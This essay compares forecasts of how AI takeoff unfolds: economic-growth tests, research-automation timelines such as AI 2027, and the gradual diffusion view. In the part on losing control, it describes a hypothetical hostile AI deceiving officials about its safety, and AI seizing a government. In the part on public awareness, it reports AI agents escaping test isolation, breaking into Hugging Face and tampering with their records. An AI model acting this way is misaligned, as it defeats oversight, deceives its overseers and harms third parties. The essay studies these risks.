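Christiano's argument concerns how much AI will do before the decisive systems arrive, and Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made a related argument about the kind of work it will do in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They expect most of the value to come from ordinary jobs, both before and after AI outperforms people at research. They disagree with the leaders of AI companies, who tend to describe AI's benefits as scientific breakthroughs.

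Erdil and Barnett first consider how much research and development (R&D) has contributed to growth. From 1988 to 2022, US output per hour worked grew by about 1.9 percent a year. By official estimates, private R&D accounted for only about 0.2 percentage points of that. Erdil and Barnett add a similar amount for publicly funded research and its wider benefits, for a total of 0.4 points, or about a fifth of the growth. Roughly half came from giving workers more and better equipment, and much of the rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

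Automating labour in general would raise output much more than automating research alone. A 1 percent increase in labour raises US output by about 0.6 percent, which Erdil and Barnett think is around five times the effect of a 1 percent increase in R&D. Employers also spend about twenty times as much on labour in general as on research labour. If AI did a large share of all work, the bigger economy could reinvest its output in more machines and more AI, and growth might reach ten times its present rate or more. Official figures may understate research, but even assuming that research causes all the productivity growth that extra labour and equipment don't explain, Erdil and Barnett find that it has only about half the effect of labour.

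Erdil and Barnett also argue that AI will have taken over many routine jobs by the time it can do all of a scientist's work. Many people expect AI to automate science first because reasoning models are good at mathematics and code, but a researcher's job includes much else. Erdil and Barnett went through fourteen tasks that a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six, including only one of the five most important. Tasks that required more than reasoning included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. To do the whole job, an AI would need to use equipment, coordinate with colleagues and manage long projects.

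Medical scientists are a weak guide to AI research, though, because AI researchers run their experiments on computers and have no tissue to prepare. The comparison between labour and research also assumes that both grow by the same percentage. A company that had automated its research could multiply its research workforce many times on computers it already owned, long before AI added a tenth to the labour of the whole economy. Research would then speed up first, even if most of AI's value still came from ordinary work.

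Erdil and Barnett reply that AI researchers need both ideas and computing power for experiments, so a research boom confined to software would soon run short of computers. To make many more chips, AI would have to spread through the semiconductor industry and its suppliers. They admit that nobody has a good estimate of how tight this constraint is.

*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a response to their article, contrasts their position with the usual story of an intelligence explosion followed by an industrial one. Erdil still doubts the usual story. In Patel's November 2026 podcast *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI would set off a large, self-sustaining acceleration in software research within three years. His median date for full automation was 2040.

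### The expected order

Taken together, these arguments predict roughly the following sequence:

1. Revenue from general AI systems keeps multiplying until it reaches trillions of dollars a year. Christiano thinks a slow takeoff is very likely if revenue reaches tens of trillions before transformative AI. If it gets only to tens or hundreds of billions, he thinks the result will depend heavily on how much value investors put on AI's future.
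2. AI takes over more and more ordinary tasks in several disruptive waves. Many workers lose their jobs, and public opinion about AI changes well before growth becomes explosive.
3. AI becomes able to do a researcher's entire job, and science and technology speed up. Christiano's test doesn't depend on this step, but Erdil and Barnett place it after the automation of many routine jobs.
4. World output doubles within four years and later within one. By the time incredibly powerful AI exists, most people have known for years that something extraordinary is going on.

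This view would be wrong if a company fully automated its AI research, or built a superintelligence, while the world economy was still growing at about its old rate.

### Whether output is a good clock

Daniel Kokotajlo, the corresponding author of AI Impacts' check and now a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks world output is the wrong thing to watch. He cares about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, which might come years before or years after growth rises. Faster growth and a loss of control would both be effects of AI, but different abilities might cause them, and each would have its own delay.

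Kokotajlo has several reasons to think that control could be lost before the economy transforms. To transform the economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, whereas a single very clever system that cost a million dollars a day could still be the power behind a political faction. New products need testing, factories and customers, and established firms obstruct them. Political and military change can be faster. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years. A hostile AI might not need to conquer anything. If it persuaded officials that its safety measures had worked and that the critics were paranoid, it would benefit from delay. Rival governments might also keep their best AI off the market, so that its abilities never reached the economy.

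Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and other peoples could do little to reverse this. Yet world output didn't clearly accelerate until the nineteenth century. Christiano disputed the example, and British population figures support him. Britain's population grew by about 0.14 percent a year from 1000 to 1500, already fast by historical standards, and by 0.39 percent from 1500 to 1700. So growth had risen in at least one of the conquering countries before 1700, even if the rise wasn't visible in the world total. Kokotajlo conceded that the example supported his view less than he had thought.

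Christiano also argued that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy a system and feel its economic effects in the months or years before a much better one appeared. Kokotajlo found these examples helpful but didn't change his mind. Some economists' forecasts support his view. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's capabilities to explode but consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest a baseline of 4 to 5 percent. At that pace output takes 14 to 18 years to double, so the explosion in capabilities would come long before any four-year doubling.

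Kokotajlo also describes how the test could be wrong in either direction. In one scenario, a human-level AI costs $10,000 for each hour of thought but is very good at predicting and persuading people. The world passes the point of no return with little warning, yet the AI is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output doubles in four years and later in one. This would count as slow under the test. In the other scenario, new technology takes years to spread. Profitable AI has alarmed everyone and research is visibly accelerating, but by the time robots reach most workplaces, far better systems exist and growth jumps from 3 percent to 300 percent. This would count as fast, although people had plenty of notice. Kokotajlo would rather judge a takeoff by what happens before the point of no return, including whether small disasters serve as warnings, how well people understand the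 risk, and how many different AI systems are competing.

Output is also hard to measure when prices change unevenly. Suppose a fixed basket of goods costs $100, and AI makes half of it ten times cheaper. The basket now costs $55. If AI had made that half ten thousand times cheaper, the basket would cost just over $50, so its price would barely reflect the much larger technical advance. Official statistics can also miss income. A report from August 2026 listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that US figures leave out most of what the chip maker Nvidia earns in the country, and so understate growth by about 0.3 percentage points.

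Christiano chose economic output because he thought it was a good indicator of other large changes, including military ones. Governments already publish output figures, and using them doesn't require agreement on what counts as AGI. But the figures help only if people act on them. Christiano expected that "probably everyone is already freaking out" by the time incredibly powerful AI appears. Yudkowsky answered with the example of Covid, when the danger was obvious and regulators still worked at their usual slow pace.

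### Christiano's position in 2026

Christiano's immediate concern has shifted from an economic boom to automated AI research. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned in September that such research could accelerate AI very soon. He thought full automation could easily be anywhere from several months to several years away. In the six months after that, he wrote, algorithms could improve more than they had in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He called the evidence for such a feedback loop very uncertain. He doesn't mention the four-year test in the statement.

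In November, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that his main worry for the very short term is the increasing automation of AI development.

If superintelligence did arrive by late 2027, the economy would almost certainly not have transformed first. After three years of growth at around 3 percent, world output would have to grow by more than 80 percent in the fourth year to complete a doubling. The takeoff might still pass the test later, if factories and other physical industries took years to catch up, but that would be too late for the test to serve as a warning. Christiano's estimate leaves a two-in-three chance that superintelligence takes longer than a year, which would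 give weaker AI more time to change the economy first.

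## The view that AI research is automated first

In the research-first view, the first big precursor is the automation of AI research, which is now Christiano's main short-term worry. People who hold this view expect a few AI companies to hand their research over to AI while most offices, factories and hospitals still run much as before. Erdil and Barnett expect nearly the reverse order.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies may well automate their research before most other work, and that full automation within a few years is a serious possibility. Its co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies are trying to automate their research, and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

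### Why research would come early

AI research takes place almost entirely on computers, so automating it does not require robots. Programs can also score many of its results, for example by testing whether a new training method produces a better model for the same computing power. AI companies have more data on their own work than anyone else does, and they employ the people best able to judge it. Chan and colleagues expect automated research to give a company a major edge over its competitors, which gives these companies a strong motive to pursue it.

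Plenty of other work, including much bookkeeping, is also digital and easy to score, but a company building AI already has the data, experts and motive to automate AI research. To automate an insurance office, it would have to learn the business from outsiders and get the insurer to agree.

Some parts of AI research are much easier to score than others. When a computer can check an answer, a model can make many attempts and learn from the ones that pass. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts models' time horizons, meaning the length, in human working time, of the tasks they complete at a given success rate. For difficult software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, it predicts a 50 percent time horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026. At a 90 percent success rate, the horizon would be more like hours or days.

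Choosing which experiment to run, a skill researchers call "research taste", is harder to score because it may take months to learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing. There are signs that AI is acquiring this skill. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems sometimes predict better than human experts which ideas will work. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, cites preliminary results in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts. But the tasks in those tests had verifiable answers, so they may not have tested the judgment that is hardest to automate.

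The remaining reason concerns what happens after an improvement. A company can put better software back to work on research almost at once, on computers it already owns. Chan and colleagues estimate how large an automated workforce those computers could support. OpenAI alone can generate around 10¹³ tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text that language models read and write), and models use about 5 × 10⁵ tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a working day. Dividing one by the other gives

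10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

or twenty million researchers, with a plausible range from two million to two hundred million. The leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's systems. It also counts workers and not results, and twenty million researchers who had to share one company's computers for their experiments would spend much of their time waiting.

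Not every improvement helps "almost at once". A better tool for running experiments is useful the same day, but a better training method helps only after somebody has trained a model with it, and the longest training runs take three months or more. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added this delay to its forecasting model, which made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower.

### The ladder in *AI 2027*

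The best-known version of the research-first view is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its research. They thought 2027 was the most likely year when they published it in April 2025, though their median dates were somewhat later.

The companion *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) divides the path to superintelligence into milestones. It first estimates how long human researchers would take to get from each milestone to the next without AI's help, using a fixed stock of computers. It then estimates how much AI would speed up the work.

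| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario | Time to the next milestone with humans only (median) | Speed of software progress, compared with humans only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best coder's job, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best AI researcher's whole job, again faster and in many copies | August 2027 | 19 years | 25 times |
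| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | November 2027 | 95 years | 250 times |
| Superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | December 2027 | | 2,000 times |

A company has a superhuman coder if it could use 5 percent of its computing power to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that coding as a whole would then go about a hundred times faster. Research would go only five times faster, because people would still have to decide what to try, wait for experiments to run and argue about the results.

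To become a superhuman AI researcher, the system also has to choose experiments well. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider several ways this could go:

- The first superhuman coder may already have the skill, or nearly have it (15 percent).
- It may need new training exercises that cost no more computing power than the old ones did, which would take human engineers about two years to build (25 percent).
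- The exercises may need far more computing power, for example because they involve managing large research projects. Humans would then need around five years to make training efficient enough (30 percent).
- Current methods may be unable to teach the skill at all, which would make it a scientific problem. They guess about five years for this too (30 percent).

With AI doing much of the work, they expect the step to take about four months. They apply the same method to the next step, which would take 19 years of human work. At 25 times the human speed it would take nine months, and at 250 times it would take four weeks. Progress speeds up from the first rate to the second during the step, and their median dates for the two milestones are four months apart.

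These medians make the forecast look more precise than it is. The gap with a median of 19 years has an 80 percent range of 2.3 to 380 years, and the gap with a median of 95 years has a range of 2.4 to a million years. Even if a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, the range for superintelligence would run from June 2027 to beyond 2100. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note that the forecast relies heavily on intuition.

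Outsiders could see the coding stage in the products they buy and in the companies' revenue, but they couldn't tell from either whether people or AI systems were choosing the companies' experiments. A superhuman AI researcher would be harder to detect, though outsiders might notice that a company had stopped hiring researchers or, if it still released its models, that they were improving faster. In the scenario, superintelligence follows the superhuman AI researcher by only four months, so statistical agencies would publish just one or two sets of quarterly growth figures in between.

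### Two years of changing dates

The forecasters revised their dates several times, sometimes earlier and sometimes later. Eli Lifland made the first change in May 2025. According to AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, he revised the model after feedback, and the predicted arrival of superhuman coders moved noticeably, but not greatly, later. In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) made a bigger change. It predicted the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had, mainly because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

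In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened and found that, on the quantitative measures, AI was progressing at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. The blog Second Thoughts objected that this figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. By the forecasters' own estimate, AI was adding only 17 percent of the predicted boost to research. That was a serious miss, because that boost drives the rest of the scenario.

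The forecast dates then started to move earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. This milestone, which had replaced the slightly harder superhuman coder, is reached when the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

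By August the forecasters had three ways to predict that date. They extrapolated the time horizon of coding tasks, the revenue of the leading AI company, and coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In the simplest version of the uplift method, the excess of uplift over 1 doubles at a steady rate. If U is today's uplift, U* is the uplift of an automated coder, and T is the doubling time, then the wait is

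T × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. These imply a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028. The date depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody knows well. With Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04, the wait would be about 44 months, until spring 2030.

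All three methods gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found "somewhat encouraging". The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three and admitted that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

They graded the scenario again in August and estimated that real events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of its pace. Its section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", had held up well, but its section on mid-2026 had not. In that section, China's government merges the country's AI projects and gives priority to acquiring computing power, and the forecasters saw no sign of this. They also doubted that the leading American companies were as secure as OpenBrain is in the scenario.

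The latest revision is the biggest. In November, METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7, which would put the world five months ahead of the original scenario. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, saw only an even chance of one arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that, before 2028, AI will be able to automate all white-collar work.

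Lifland and colleagues tried several methods, which gave dates for a superhuman AI researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest date came from keeping only the simulated futures from their existing model that matched METR's estimate of the acceleration. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, the model had given less than a 4 percent chance of an acceleration that large by November. So either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high, and a forecast that combines the two has the problems of both. The forecasters published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

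FutureSearch, an outside forecasting group that had reviewed the original models, expected superhuman coders to arrive later than the models predicted because of research bottlenecks, the companies' commercial incentives and government intervention. The scenario seemed far-fetched to the group at the time, but a year later it found many of the predictions uncomfortably close to reality.

### What AI researchers expect

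For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the others came from industry and nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and what risks and remedies the researchers saw.

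Seventeen interviewees described roughly the same progression. AI first speeds up human researchers, then handles parts of a project while people set the direction, and finally runs whole research cycles alone. This progression is less detailed than Kokotajlo and Lifland's and stops at an earlier stage. Its last stage also requires less, since a system could run whole cycles without matching the best human researcher. The interviewees disagreed about what would happen after that stage.

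They also disagreed about how hard it would be to get there. Most researchers at the leading companies saw a clear path through steady improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One professor, however, saw nothing to prevent AI from doing a PhD student's work, which he described as a huge search through possible settings for a model. A PhD student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can recognise such ideas in advance, but still expected AI to find significantly better ways of training models within a year or two.

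Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this same skill separates a superhuman AI researcher from a superhuman coder, so optimists and sceptics at least agree on where automation might stall.

The interviewees had several explanations for the split, none of which shows which group is right. Company researchers had watched objections fail one after another, and their managers encouraged them to discuss these scenarios. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism and treats talk of an intelligence explosion as slightly disreputable. Believers also tend to leave universities for the companies, which have reason to exaggerate to impress investors.

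The study is better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each opinion. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven accepted. Some had published on self-improving AI, and ten came through personal contacts or recommendations. The interviews are also old for such a fast-moving subject. Eight of the researchers named coding ability as a milestone to watch, and several mentioned the length of task AI could complete, such as a 40-hour project. By September 2026, Chan and colleagues could report that the best systems completed AI research tasks that take experts hours to days.

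### Chips, robots and factories

On the research-first view, acceleration starts with software. Forethought's account also includes feedback loops in chip technology and chip production, which depend much more on the physical world.

A software improvement is a file that a company can copy to every computer it owns. A better chip design also starts as a file, and AI already helps with some chip design, but someone has to manufacture and install the chips before they can speed up any research. Making more chips than existing factories can produce takes even longer, because it requires new buildings, specialised machines, power and materials. Chan and colleagues note that hardware improvements usually depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years.

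Suppose one round of improvement takes three months in software, a year in chip design and three years in chip production. After three years, the software loop has run twelve times, the design loop three times and the production loop once. The slower loops could still matter a great deal, because they would start with the much better AI that the software loop had produced and would supply new computing power just when software research might be running short of it.

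Physical industry would grow fastest if robots did the building, because the supply of workers now limits how fast factories can expand, and human populations take decades to double. If robots and factories could make all the parts of more robots and factories, industry could double in the time it took to copy itself. If that took a year, industry would grow about a thousandfold in a decade. The economy would then go through the kind of boom that Christiano originally predicted, but after the decisive AI systems arrived rather than before.

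It is much less certain that this boom would quickly follow a software breakthrough. Chan and colleagues warn that even AI that surpassed humans in general might not speed up technology much, since scientific experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time. The AI Futures Project's model leaves out automated chip design and production, so its forecasters use their judgment to adjust for them. Lifland shortens the model's predicted takeoff. Brendan Halstead thinks that including automated hardware research would make a takeoff of more than five years quite unlikely, but he also allows for unknown delays by setting a minimum of six months between an automated coder and AI that outperforms top experts in a quarter of his simulated futures.

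### Why outsiders might see little

AI companies use their newest systems internally first, and most of the relevant evidence, such as the share of research that AI does, exists only inside the companies, though some publish part of it voluntarily. Chan and colleagues say existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover companies' use of AI in their own research or don't specify what to report. They want governments to consider requiring companies to report standard figures on automation and the pace of progress.

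Companies might also decide not to sell their best systems. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer on this, half expected companies to keep research-capable models to themselves, a fifth expected a public release, and the others thought it would depend on the company or the government. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, with 17 of 25 expecting companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for internal use.

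The most common reason for secrecy was that a released model would help competitors. Another was the shortage of computing power, since a company can't use the same chips to serve customers and to run its own research. One researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries. But companies need revenue to satisfy investors, and a startup founder argued that holding a model back was too expensive for companies that had to raise another $20 billion every year. A company could also keep its largest model private and sell a smaller one trained to imitate it. Customers would then see steady progress without knowing how far ahead the private model was.

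Public signs may not be enough to alarm people either. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* predicted that AI would frighten people with hacking before anything like bioterrorism. A serious hacking incident happened in 2026. OpenAI had assigned about 1,200 AI agents to cybersecurity tests that were supposed to stay isolated. The agents got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done.

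A commenter on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) wrote that most of the public had not heard about the incident, and that most of those who had heard about it dismissed it as hype. Public awareness was also the scenario's biggest error by the forecasters' own measure, a survey of how important people consider AI, which had not risen as predicted. The forecasters thought they might have picked the wrong survey, because AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before. The commenter trusted the survey over the forecasters' impression, because forecasters mostly meet people who already care about AI.

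### What would count against the view

The clearest evidence against the research-first view would be AI that had transformed law, accounting, customer service and many other fields while people still did most AI research. Early 2026 looked slightly like this. The forecasters estimated that the leading AI companies' revenue was at 80 percent of its predicted level, while AI's boost to research was at 17 percent of its predicted level. According to a reply quoted by Second Thoughts, revenue later exceeded the prediction. But customers can spend billions on AI without the economy changing much, and if METR's November estimate is right, the boost to research has since exceeded its prediction too.

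A long delay between the automation of coding and the automation of research would also count against this view. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 90 percent chance that a superhuman AI researcher would follow a superhuman coder within about a year. If AI wrote all of a company's code for several years and people still had to choose the experiments, the delay would be much longer than they expected. Research might also stop accelerating after it was automated, for example because the company ran out of computing power for experiments. The view would then be right that AI research is automated first, but wrong that the acceleration would continue.

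Tadepalli (2026) objects in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that good performance in other fields may require data that companies can collect only slowly, by working in those fields. Lifland and colleagues treat the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything as one more research problem, which the automated researchers will solve. METR's report measures progress in AI research at one company, so it can't show whether other fields require such data. Tadepalli also suspects that part of Anthropic's acceleration came from having more computing power for experiments, rather than from AI doing the research. If other fields do require slowly collected data, AI companies could automate their own research within a few years and still need much longer to automate everyone else's work.

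## The view that change stays gradual

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor think that if AI companies automate their own research first, automating everyone else's work would take decades. They are the best-known defenders of the diffusion view, which they set out in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025.

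They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They expect AI to change work about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but at the pace of those earlier technologies and with people and institutions in control throughout. They consider superintelligence, as writers usually describe it, an incoherent idea. The essay's argument against a singularity covers only the coming decades. They decline to forecast what comes after the world of advanced AI they describe, a task like predicting computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution.

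### Four stages

Economists who study technology distinguish invention, innovation (turning an invention into products) and diffusion (the spread of those products through society). Narayanan and Kapoor split diffusion in two, because people can start using a tool long before their employers reorganise work around it. Narayanan's slides for a talk also titled *AI as Normal Technology* give an example, a measure and some speed limits for each stage:

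| Stage | Example from software | What slows it | What measures it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Language models | Researchers crowd around the same ideas | Benchmarks |
| Products | AI code editors | Systems are capable but unreliable | Studies of how much a tool helps professionals |
| Early adoption | People make simple apps with AI | Users need time to learn, and errors can be dangerous | Surveys |
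| Reorganised work | Software tailored to each user | Organisations, laws and customs have to change | Economic statistics |

The limit on invention is the weakest of the four. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the number of AI papers doubles in under two years, but central ideas are harder to replace in fields with more papers. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor say their conclusion would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because they think AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its use. On this point they disagree most with the research-first view, in which faster invention drives everything else.

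Products take longer to develop when developers can learn only from real use. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis on the blog Second Thoughts, compares two systems that improved through feedback. DeepMind's AlphaZero played chess against itself and surpassed every human after three hours of training. Waymo's self-driving cars took about twenty years to develop, because each stage required careful trials on the road. AlphaZero could lose millions of games without harming anyone, but a car company can't put ten times as many cars on the road until its current ones are safe. Many offices have a milder version of the problem, because much of what their employees know isn't written down.

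A product also has to be reliable. An AI agent that succeeds at 70 percent of its tasks might always succeed at the same 70 percent, in which case a company can give it only those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task 30 percent of the time. Both agents would usually get the same benchmark score. In the July lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) reported that the accuracy of leading models had risen sharply over about two years, while their reliability, by his team's measures, had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

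Counting users can make adoption look faster than it is. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The study behind these figures estimated that it raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, equivalent to saving a quarter of each hour in which people used it.

Adoption is slower still where mistakes are serious. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier examined about fifty uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these still relied on statistical methods that were decades old. A newer tool for detecting sepsis, from the health software company Epic, based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals.

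### Electricity in factories

For the last stage, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the economic historian Paul David's study of how American factories adopted electricity. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. They took roughly two more decades to reach half, and the large gains in productivity came in the 1920s.

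A steam-powered factory had one big engine, which turned a long shaft. Belts ran from the shaft to the machines, so the machines had to stand where the belts could reach them. The first owners to electrify mostly replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved them little. The main advantage of electricity was that every machine could have its own small motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, but that required new buildings, different training and new ways of managing people, so many waited until their old factories wore out.

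Narayanan thinks companies that try to replace a worker with an AI agent are repeating the first owners' mistake. He said in July 2026 that the reorganisation of work had not really started, even in software, where AI has spread fastest.

The case shows that a useful invention can take forty years to deliver its benefits, but some of that delay had causes that AI doesn't share. Power companies had to build generating stations and lay cables, while AI reaches offices through computers and networks that already exist. A new firm can also organise itself around AI from its first day, without waiting for an old factory to wear out. And AI may be able to help managers reorganise their companies, which electric motors couldn't do. These differences are reasons to expect a delay of less than forty years, though we can't tell from them how much less.

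### Work that stays slow

Economists have a different argument for gradual change, which doesn't depend on how quickly people adopt new technology. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on essential tasks that are hard to improve, often called weak links.

Suppose every unit of some product takes one hour of design and one hour of assembly. A hundred workers, half in each job, make 50 units an hour. AI then does all the design instantly and for free. If the fifty designers move to assembly, output doubles to 100 units an hour, and no further improvement in design can raise it. If the designers can't learn to assemble, output stays at 50.

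More generally, if a share s of the work becomes k times as fast, the rest stays the same, and workers can move freely, output grows by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. When s is one half, making that half ten times as fast multiplies output by 1.8, and making it a hundred times as fast multiplies it by 1.98. Even infinite speed would only double output. The limit rises to 10 times the original output when AI does nine-tenths of the work, and to 100 times when it does 99 percent.

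The formula limits how far output can rise but not how quickly. A doubling spread over twenty years would add about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth, a strong but recognisable boom. A doubling within four years would satisfy Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. Even if the weak-link argument is right, growth stays near its usual pace only if AI spreads slowly or the share of work it can do rises slowly.

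The ceiling also exists only if the remaining work is essential. If customers will accept a cheap automated product in place of the slow one, output can rise much further. And if machines can do every task, no slow task remains to limit output. Aghion, Jones and Jones accept this, and some versions of their model produce a singularity once automation is complete. Their argument therefore gives little reason to expect gradual change if AI and robots will soon do all the work.

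In a 2023 essay, the economist Eli Dourado suggested that the weak links might be housing, health, energy and transport, which make up a large part of the economy and where rules and physical work limit output more than a shortage of ideas does. An AI might design an apartment building in a minute, but the developer would still need a permit, a construction crew and perhaps a year to deal with neighbours' objections. Narayanan makes the same point about medicine, where clinical trials can involve thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years.

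Rules differ between countries, though, and governments can change them, especially if a rival is growing much faster. Dourado's argument is also about output, so Kokotajlo's objection to judging timing by output applies to it. An AI that could seize control of a government wouldn't be held back by rules such as building permits.

### What the diffusion view predicts

On this view, benchmark scores should keep rising much faster than productivity. Narayanan and Kapoor's standard example is GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023 that reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the American bar exam, but a lawyer's job isn't answering exam questions. The parts of a job that are easiest to test also tend to be the easiest to automate. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest was deciding what to build and taking responsibility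 for the result. By the formula above, engineers would be 1.5 times as productive if coding took no time.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect jobs to change a great deal but slowly, with more and more people specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it, much as factory workers came to supervise machines. They think people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next fifty years. Their evidence on particular occupations is less clear. In 2025 they named translators as one of the few groups that had lost substantial numbers of jobs to AI, but in 2026 Narayanan said that translator employment had stayed more or less stable.

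If this view is right, AI's effects on the world should also show no sustained acceleration. AI research is a partial exception, because Narayanan and Kapoor allowed that progress in AI methods might speed up enormously. They still thought it more likely that automation would gradually take on a larger role in research than that self-improvement would begin at a single moment. A steep rise in benchmark scores would therefore be strong evidence for the research-first view but not much evidence against theirs.

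This makes the view hard to test early. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warn readers not to become more sceptical of their thesis after a new breakthrough or less sceptical after a disappointing model. They call their claim weak, almost a tautology for those who already share it. It has consequences, but most would take years to observe.

Narayanan and Kapoor made one prediction that is easier to check, which is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think luck limits how accurate forecasts can be and that good human teams are already close to that limit. Scott Alexander, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, replied that evolution never selected humans for accurate forecasting, so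 there is no reason to think they have reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the limit has little to do with biology, because people forecast with data, training and tools, including AI.

### What would change their minds

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with Kokotajlo, Lifland and others in Asterisk, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It came out of a two-day workshop that July, where people from both camps looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none.

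Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI". They defined this as AI that learns, adapts, works alone and coordinates at least as well as the best humans, and does virtually everything they do faster and cheaper. Before that point, they expected progress to accelerate, but not dramatically, because automating one part of AI research would leave another part as the bottleneck. They thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 but still sometimes fail to book a flight at the end of 2029.

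They also agreed on what would refute the diffusion view. If companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework will have failed or stopped being useful. Two months earlier, they had written that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, and that if they were wrong, it would probably be about nearly everything.

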